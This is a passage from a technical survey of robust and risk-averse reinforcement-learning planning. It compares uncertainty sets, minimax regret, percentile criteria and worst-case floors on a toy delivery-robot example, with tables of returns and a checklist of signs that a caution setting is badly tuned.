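More recent work differs mainly in what the adversary can change. *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis, 2026) lists the training environment, the agent's actions and a model that the agent has learned from data. Herremans and colleagues published a method of the last type in 2025. They associate adversarial training with instability and reduced performance, and their 2026 method avoids adversarial training by adding robustness only after the agent is trained.

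### Adding robustness after training

The method of Herremans and colleagues starts with an ordinary agent that has learned a policy, a value function and several models of its environment. Before each action, the agent does the following:

1. It proposes several sequences of actions, starting from its learned policy.
2. It uses a learned model to predict the next state for each sequence.
3. It shifts the predicted state, within a fixed distance, in the direction that lowers its estimated value most.
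4. It continues from the shifted state to the next prediction, but stops early if its models disagree too much.
5. It favours the sequences with the highest resulting values and repeats the search a few times before acting.

This uncertainty set limits how far the next state can move, rather than how much its probability can change. This suits simulated robots whose movements are almost deterministic. If the nominal model gives one next state a probability of 1, a relative-entropy set of any size allows only that state, while a set based on distance also allows nearby states.

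Herremans and colleagues tested the method on two standard simulated robots after changing their physical properties. For Hopper, a one-legged jumping robot, they changed the torso's mass and the friction, and for Reacher, a robot arm, the damping and the gear ratio. They trained five agents for each robot and averaged each agent's returns over 20 test runs. The ordinary agents' returns fell as the changes grew. The robust planner reduced the drop in every comparison, whether one property was changed or two at once. The paper plots the returns but doesn't tabulate them, so it is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

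The planner was also run without the pessimistic shifts to check where the improvement came from. Looking ahead helped significantly on Reacher even without the shifts, but on Hopper the shifts were often the only source of the improvement. The rule for stopping early was essential. In a test on Reacher without it, the robust planner did worse than the ordinary agent because the search exploited errors in the learned models.

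The size of the set mattered too. On Hopper with a changed torso mass, settings between 0.045 and 0.075 gave similar results, but performance deteriorated at 0.12. Looking further ahead also helped, up to about 70 steps, after which prediction errors accumulated.

The method has no general guarantee of robustness. The adversary looks for states that would be bad for the original policy, although the agent no longer follows that policy exactly. With one step of lookahead, the calculation is one pass of robust value iteration. More steps make it more pessimistic, but it doesn't necessarily approach the true worst-case value. Herremans and colleagues argue that the difference often matters little in control problems, since a fall that Hopper can't recover from is bad under either standard.

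Another drawback is planning time. For Hopper, with a lookahead of 20 steps, each decision took between 0.09 and 0.15 seconds on four types of graphics processor. The standard Hopper simulation takes a new action every 0.008 seconds, so a physical robot with the same control rate couldn't use the method without a large speed-up. The robustness experiments used a longer lookahead of 40 steps. Reacher needed between 0.014 and 0.024 seconds per decision, close to the 0.02 seconds between its actions.

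The main practical advantage is that an operator can change the size of the set without retraining the agent, but choosing the size still takes experiments. Herremans and colleagues increased the allowed shift until performance in the unchanged environment collapsed, tightened the limit on disagreement between the models, and repeated this until robustness stopped improving. If an engineer knows that a robot's load may be 20% heavier than planned, there is no formula for converting that figure into a distance between states.

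## Measuring what caution costs and choosing a setting

Each of these methods leaves the operator with a number to choose, and no formula gives its cost for a particular task. The operator has to measure it:

1. Solve the task for several settings, from risk-neutral up to one at which more caution no longer changes the policy.
2. For each policy, record the average return, the average over the worst 5% of runs and the worst possible return under the nominal model.
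3. Measure the average again under perturbed models, for example with each doubtful probability at the upper limit that the data allow.
4. Discard the dominated policies.
5. Compare what each increase in caution costs with what it gains, and choose from the remaining policies.

Finding the worst possible return requires minimax planning over a list of possible transitions, because a simulation gives only the worst return seen so far.

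### Switching points in the delivery example

With only three actions, the first step comes down to finding the settings at which the robot changes its choice.

| Method | Parameter | Ledge to detour | Detour to stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted surprises | κ | 0.492 | 0.9997 |
| Exponential utility | β | 0.0643 | 6.9 |
| CVaR | α | 0.37 | 0.0012 |
| Robust, total variation | σ | 0.11 | 0.86 |
| Robust, relative entropy | δ | 0.058 | 5.5 |
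| Worst of N draws | N | 3 | 1,945 |

Caution increases as α falls and as the other parameters rise. The minimax criterion has no parameter and always keeps the robot at the depot.

To compare settings across methods, a designer can convert them into the fall probability that each one implies. At the first switch this is about 0.134 for κ and α, 0.139 for relative entropy and 0.16 for total variation, while the nominal probability is 0.05. (Exponential utility implies 0.27, but it also adds the adversary's penalty back to the value.)

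The next table has the measurements for steps 2 and 3. In the perturbed model, the probability of a fall is 0.216, the upper limit after one fall in 20 crossings.

| Action | Average | Average, perturbed | Worst 5% | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ledge | 8.50 | 3.52 | −20 | −20 |
| Detour | 5.99 | 5.99 | 5.86 | −1 |
| Stay | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

No action dominates another. Switching from the ledge to the detour lowers the average return by 2.507 points and raises the worst case from −20 to −1. Switching from the detour to staying lowers the average by another 5.993 points and raises the worst case from −1 to 0. Each point of improvement in the worst case therefore lowers the average by 0.13 points in the first switch and 5.99 in the second, about 45 times as much. Staying is also worse than the detour over the worst 5% of runs, so it suits only an owner who can't accept a single late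 parcel.

This division also helps when a paper recommends a setting. *Posture and Sustainment Optimization Under Adversarial Uncertainty* (2026), which concerns the placement of assets rather than reinforcement learning, measured a worst-case score at several levels of robustness. Levels up to 0.2 made no detectable difference. Level 0.4 raised the score from 0.261 to 0.271 and lowered placement quality by 2.1%, while level 0.8 raised the score to 0.309 and lowered quality by 10.7%. The paper credits level 0.4 with most of the gain, but by these figures it achieves only about a fifth of the gain at level 0.8. The score rose by nearly the same amount for each percent of quality lost in both steps, so there is no obvious reason to stop at 0.4.

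### Two deliveries and a floor on the total

A single trip allows few compromises. With two trips and no discounting, the second choice can depend on the first trip's result, and seven policies are undominated.

| First trip | Second trip | Average | Worst 5% | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ledge | Ledge | 17.00 | −11.5 | −40 |
| Ledge | Ledge, but detour after a fall | 16.87 | −14.0 | −21 |
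| Ledge | Ledge, but stay after a fall | 16.58 | −20.0 | −20 |
| Detour | Ledge, but detour after a late parcel | 14.49 | −14.0 | −14 |
| Detour | Detour | 11.99 | 11.7 | −2 |
| Detour | Detour, but stay after a late parcel | 11.98 | 11.6 | −1 |
| Stay | Stay | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Taking the detour after a fall raises the worst-case return by 19 points and lowers the average return by only 0.125 points. But it also makes the worst 5% of runs worse, because the ledge usually recovers 10 points after a fall and the detour recovers only 6.

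The table omits the plan that static CVaR produced for two deliveries at α = 0.35. That plan averages 14.62 and its worst case is −40, so two ledge trips dominate it on both measures. But over the worst 35% of runs, it averages 12.05, compared with 11.43 for two ledge trips. An operator who cares about a particular tail should add the average over that tail to the comparison before discarding any plan.

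Small differences also take many simulated runs to detect. The operator needs about 45,000 independent runs of each of the first two policies for the 0.125-point difference between them to equal two standard errors. If both policies get the same random outcome on every trip where they take the same route, about 620 pairs of runs are enough.

Coraluppi and Marcus proposed a mixed criterion that finds the policies in this table directly. The owner sets a floor, the lowest total they will accept, and the planner finds the policy with the highest average among those whose total can never fall below it. (Coraluppi and Marcus minimise costs, so their limit is a ceiling.) With a floor of −15, the planner selects the fourth policy, which averages 14.49.

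Every undominated policy has the highest average among policies whose worst case meets some floor. If the floor is the policy's own worst case, any other policy that met it with a higher average would dominate the first, so no such policy exists.

Coraluppi and Marcus also state that the mixed criterion never selects a dominated policy. This holds only if the planner chooses the policy with the better worst case when two policies above the floor have the same average. Exponential utility did select a dominated policy in their three-action example.

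Maximizing a weighted sum of average and worst case would miss the third, fourth and fifth policies in the table at every weight, even though they are undominated. Tossing a coin between two policies doesn't help either. The mixture's worst case is the lower of the two worst cases, and its average lies between the two averages, so the policy with the higher average is at least as good as the mixture on both counts. Coraluppi and Marcus conclude that undominated policies never need to be random.

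When the robot can see its state, a planner can apply the mixed criterion as follows:

1. Use minimax planning to find the best total that the robot can still guarantee from each state with each number of steps left.
2. Rule out any action that could lead to a next state where the total so far plus the guaranteed remainder is below the floor.
3. Work backwards from the last step and choose the remaining action with the highest average, treating the total so far as part of the state.

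The total so far determines how much the robot can still lose without dropping below the floor. With a floor of −15, a robot that has earned 6 points can take the ledge, since a fall would leave it at −14. A robot with a late parcel has −1, and a fall would leave it at −21. If the robot can't keep track of its total, the best policy that stays above the floor is to take two detours, which averages 2.5 points less.

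This approach requires solving a larger planning problem than exponential utility does. In discounted tasks that never end, Coraluppi and Marcus again plan for only a limited number of steps. Losses after those steps can push the total slightly below the floor, so the owner has to allow a small violation.

Like the minimax criterion, the floor rules out an action however small the chance of a bad result. But in the corridor every policy has a worst case of 0, so a floor of 0 allows them all, and the robot sets off because moving has the higher average.

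### The trade-off curve for errors in the model

The mixed criterion guards against bad luck under known probabilities. For errors in the model, the operator instead compares a policy's average under the nominal model with its average under the worst model in an uncertainty set. Xu and Mannor (2006), in *The Robustness-Performance Tradeoff in Markov Decision Processes*, call these performance P and robustness R and maximise

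λP(π) + (1 − λ)R(π)

for every weight λ between 0 and 1. If only the rewards are uncertain, and independently so in each state, they can compute the whole curve.

The simplest case is one where each reward may be lower or higher than its nominal value r(s,a) by up to a margin d(s,a). The worst model then takes the full margin off every reward. The weighted sum is the return of an ordinary decision problem with rewards

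r(s,a) − (1 − λ)d(s,a)

For more complicated reward sets, Xu and Mannor describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state. The nominal return is linear in these frequencies, and linear programming duality turns the worst-case return into linear constraints. This gives a linear programme in which λ appears only in the objective.

As λ increases, each solution stays optimal over a range of values before another replaces it. The algorithm starts at λ = 0, finds the next value at which the optimal solution changes, moves to the neighbouring solution and repeats until λ = 1. This can take exponentially many steps in theory, but Xu and Mannor report that it works well in practice. A weighted sum finds the whole curve here because R is an average, unlike the worst outcome of a run. Choosing between two policies by coin toss therefore gives values of P and R between those of the two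 policies, or better.

The test problem is a machine that wears out. At each stage the operator either replaces it at a known price or keeps it running at a cost that becomes more uncertain as the wear increases. The figures are costs, so lower is better.

| Policy | Nominal cost | Worst-case cost |
|---|---|---|
| Best for the nominal model | 16.79 | 29.28 |
| Most robust | 18.76 | 25.68 |

Full robustness raises the nominal cost by 11.7% and lowers the worst-case cost by 12.3%, and many compromises are available between the nominal and fully robust solutions. Xu and Mannor then simulated each solution 300 times with random costs centred on the nominal ones. Solutions for the nominal model did best on average but did worse under measures that penalise high costs heavily. Some robustness therefore helped a risk-averse operator even though the nominal costs were right on average.

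With uncertain transitions, the best compromise between nominal and worst-case performance may require the agent to remember earlier states. In Xu and Mannor's example, the agent enters the left or right room with equal probability. The left room leads to a prize of 10 under the nominal model and to a junction under the worst one. The right room always leads to the junction. There, the agent can accept 5 points or take a gamble worth 8 under the nominal model and 4 under the worst one.

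If P and R have equal weight, an agent that arrives from the right should gamble, because 8 + 4 is more than 5 + 5. An agent that arrives from the left should take the 5 points. In the nominal model it never reaches the junction from the left, so only the worst model matters, and 5 is more than 4. This policy has P = 9 and R = 4.5. A policy that ignores the route can get the same R by tossing a coin at the junction, but its P is only 8.25.

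The number of histories an agent might have to remember grows quickly, and Xu and Mannor conclude from the example that the problem is intractable in general, but they don't prove it. A designer can still solve the robust problem for several sizes of uncertainty set and plot P and R for each policy to compare them, though some better compromises may be missing from the plot.

### Choosing among equally robust policies

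Robust planning can also reduce performance without adding robustness. Grand-Clément considers a policy's average return under each of several candidate models. Several policies can tie for the best worst-case average. At least one of them is undominated, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every model and better in some, but others may be dominated.

Abate, Badings and colleagues (2025) propose a way to choose among such policies in *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes*. A policy is best-effort if no other policy does at least as well under every model in the uncertainty set and better under at least one. They look for a policy that is both best-effort and optimal in the worst case, and prove that one always exists when the uncertainty is independent between states.

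In their example, one action reaches a rewarding state with probability ξ and another with probability 2ξ, where ξ can be anything from 0 to 0.5. At ξ = 0 neither action ever succeeds, so every policy has a worst-case return of 0. For any other ξ, the second action is better. At ξ = 0.5, with their discount factor of 0.9, the second action is worth 6.21 and the first is worth 4.50.

Their algorithm has three stages:

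1. Run robust value iteration and keep every action that is optimal in the worst case.
2. If several policies remain, run it again on those actions under the most favourable transitions in the set.
3. If there is still a tie, prefer the policy whose return rises fastest as the transitions move away from the worst case, and then the one whose return falls most slowly as they move away from the best case.

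Abate and colleagues tested this on a slippery grid where each move came in two versions with the same worst-case chance of slipping. One version always had that chance, while the other might slip less often. PRISM, a standard tool for analysing decision processes, mostly kept whichever version came first in its input. It selected the better version in 85% to 90% of states when that version came first, but in only 21% to 23% when it came last. Adding the second stage always raised the share to 100%.

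The second stage raised the running time from about 2 seconds to about 4 on grids with 100 and 900 states, and added about 11% with 10,000 states. In a separate implementation for more general uncertainty sets, it increased the running time by about two thirds. Comparing rates of change, as in the third stage, added less than 10% and also found the better action everywhere.

These figures count good actions, not steps saved, and the grid was designed to contain ties. In the delivery example, the three actions tie only at isolated settings, so the method would rarely matter. It helps most in tasks like the corridor, where all choices are equal in the worst case. Abate and colleagues leave near-ties to future work. A designer who trusts the nominal model can also break ties by average return under that model. The chosen policy is best-effort unless another policy also ties with it on average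 return.

### Minimax regret

Another response to excessive caution is to change what counts as a bad result. A policy's regret in a model is the difference between its average return and the best average return any policy could achieve in that model. Under minimax regret, the planner chooses the policy whose largest regret across the models is smallest.

Suppose again that the robot has fallen once in 20 crossings. If the planner applies the 5% rule at both ends, the fall probability lies between 0.0026 and 0.216, and the ledge's average score drops from 9.92 to 3.52 points across that range. The ledge's largest regret is 2.48, in the model where a fall is most likely. The detour's largest regret is 3.93, in the model where the ledge is almost safe, and staying has a largest regret of 9.92. On this evidence, a robust planner takes the detour, but a minimax-regret planner takes the ledge.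 If the robot may choose at random, taking the ledge with probability 0.61 reduces the largest regret to 1.52.

Regret also remains useful when every policy has the same worst case. Kleine Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues (2023), in *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning*, point out that an unrestricted adversary could set every reward to zero, which makes all policies equally bad. No policy has any regret in that world, so it doesn't affect a choice based on regret.

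*Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2009) applies the minimax regret criterion to uncertain rewards. If the chosen policy's largest regret is 2, no other policy can beat it by more than 2 points, whichever rewards in the set of possible rewards are true.

They also used regret to decide which rewards to ask a user about. On random problems with 50 unknown rewards, their planner found a provably optimal policy after fewer than 100 yes-or-no questions on average, even though about two thirds of the original uncertainty remained. Its policies were much closer to the true optimum than those of a planner that maximised the worst case. In the main comparison the two planners also asked different questions, so the criterion doesn't explain the whole gap.

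The main practical drawback of minimax regret is the computation it requires. Robust value iteration lets the adversary choose separately at each step, so using it for regret would allow the rewards to change during the run. Regan and Boutilier keep the rewards consistent by solving a series of optimisation problems with a yes-or-no variable for each state and action, which is feasible only for small tasks. An approximation was much faster, with an average error well under 10%. *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2020) handles uncertain costs and transitions with a dynamic programming method that is exact when the uncertainties are independent. When they are linked, better solutions take more computing time.

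A more basic objection is that regret depends on options the agent never takes. Suppose a new tunnel would earn 9 points if the ledge is at its most dangerous and lose 10 if it is at its safest. The ledge's regret in the dangerous model rises to 5.48, while the detour's largest regret is still 3.93 and the tunnel's is 19.92. A robot that has to commit to one route now switches from the ledge to the detour because of a tunnel it will not use. Minimizing regret also doesn't protect against ruin, since a huge loss causes no regret if every other policy would have lost as much.

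### Percentile criteria

A planner who can say how likely each model is can use those probabilities instead of treating all the models alike. Erick Delage and Shie Mannor studied percentile criteria for doing this in *Percentile optimization for Markov decision processes with parameter uncertainty* (2010). The owner chooses an acceptable chance of falling short of the guaranteed return, say 5%, and the planner looks for the policy that guarantees the highest average return with 95% probability, given the uncertainty about the model.

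If all fall probabilities were equally likely before any crossings, then after one fall in 20 crossings there is a 5% chance that the true probability exceeds 0.207. The ledge's guaranteed figure is then 3.8 points, so the robot takes the detour. It takes the ledge only if the owner accepts a chance of disappointment above about 21%.

This tolerance is easier to explain to an owner than a distance between probability distributions. *Risk Aversion to Parameter Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2019) treats it as an adjustable level of conservatism, which becomes ordinary robust planning when the owner tolerates no chance of disappointment.

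The percentile criterion can also be much less pessimistic than an uncertainty set built for the same purpose. *Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example with one step and three outcomes, worth 0.25, 0.25 and −1. The third outcome has an average probability of about 0.05, so the expected return is about 0.19. For a tolerance of 20%, a published method of building sets gives a worst-case value of 0.025, while the percentile calculated from the same distribution is about 0.15. The set is too large because it limits errors in every direction, but only errors that make the third outcome more likely reduce the return.

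Against this, Delage and Mannor proved that the general problem is NP-hard, so no efficient exact method is likely to exist. *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* (2019) therefore goes back to uncertainty sets as an approximation. The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes another approximation by Delage and Mannor, with an error of order

1/√(qn)

where q is the tolerated chance and n the number of observations of the least-tried action in any state. One neglected action can therefore spoil the guarantee for the whole task.

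The planner also needs a prior distribution over models, and the answer depends on that prior when there is little data. Regan and Boutilier add that the criterion gives no bound on performance. At a tolerance of 5%, models with a combined probability of 4% have no influence, however large their losses. Averaging over the worst 5% of models, as CVaR does with outcomes, would include those losses.

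### Making losses comparable across tasks

A loss of 2.507 points means little to someone who doesn't know the delivery task. Converting it to a percentage doesn't solve this, because percentages depend on where the scale starts. In the machine example, robustness raised the nominal cost by 11.7%. If the accounts also included a fixed rent of 100, the same decision would raise it by only 1.7%.

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) examines several reference points for AI systems that pursue the wrong goal, where the problem of scale is the same. In the next table, the risk-neutral optimum of 8.5 counts as 100%, and only the zero point changes.

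| Zero point | Its value | Detour | Stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest possible return | −20 | 91% | 70% |
| Random choice of action | 4.83 | 32% | −132% |
| No robot | 0 | 71% | 0% |

Measuring scores from the lowest possible return makes staying at the depot look respectable, and a higher ledge would raise the scores further. Random actions are a common reference point in reinforcement learning, but Marklund and colleagues object that they are nearly harmless in some environments and disastrous in others.

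The most useful way to measure the value lost to caution is to set the value without an agent to zero. A policy then scores above zero if it does some good, below zero if it does harm, and exactly zero if the robot never leaves the depot. On this scale, the detour loses 29% of the value the robot could add. The percentage becomes unstable if even the best policy adds almost nothing, so the operator should also report the loss in points.

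For harm below that baseline, Marklund and colleagues add a second reference, the orthogonal value. This is the value of a course of events that has nothing to do with what the designer wants, such as a city in a computer game reduced to a random arrangement of blocks. Performance V is η-catastrophic if

V ≤ ηV⊥ + (1 − η)V∅

where V∅ is the value without an agent and V⊥ the orthogonal value. In their grid example these are about 7.8 and 0, so an agent that achieves 3.9 has undone half of what was there before.

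The delivery task has no obvious orthogonal value. If the owner set it at −500, to represent losing the whole depot, a fall would score 0.04. This stretches the definition, which applies to expected performance rather than a single run, but it lets the owner compare this fall with one of the same size in a much smaller business.

### Signs of a bad setting

Some failures show up in the measurements before the robot leaves the depot.

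| Sign | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The agent refuses to act, and its average equals the value without an agent | The worst case outweighs everything else | Convert the setting into implied probabilities and reduce it if they are implausible |
| All actions have equal values, or the policy changes when the designer lists them in another order | A possible but very unlikely run gives every policy the same worst case | Break ties by average return, or limit the number of failures per run |
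| An estimate collapses after one reading and never recovers | The update can only lower values, or gives one bad surprise enormous weight | Check the reading, then repeat the learning without it if it was false |
| The agent becomes more cautious as the task gets longer | The method applies the risk measure again at every step | Compare the planner's value with simulated totals for 1, 10 and 100 trips |
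| Returns hold up under the training disturbances but not under others | The uncertainty set or the adversary covered too few kinds of error | Test with a kind of disturbance that played no part in training |

A real disaster and a faulty sensor can produce the same outlier in the data. If removing one reading changes the policy, the designer should find out what caused that reading before deciding whether to keep it.

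A designer who tests only short tasks can easily miss that caution grows with task length. If simulated totals almost never come near the planner's value, as with nested CVaR over 100 ledge trips, the setting is too cautious for a task of that length.

The last failure is the hardest to detect, because an agent can pass every test that resembles its training. A designer who varied only the chance of a fall during training should also test a heavier parcel or a blocked detour. If the agent trained against an adversary, the designer should train a new adversary against the finished policy, since the first may have missed the policy's weak points.
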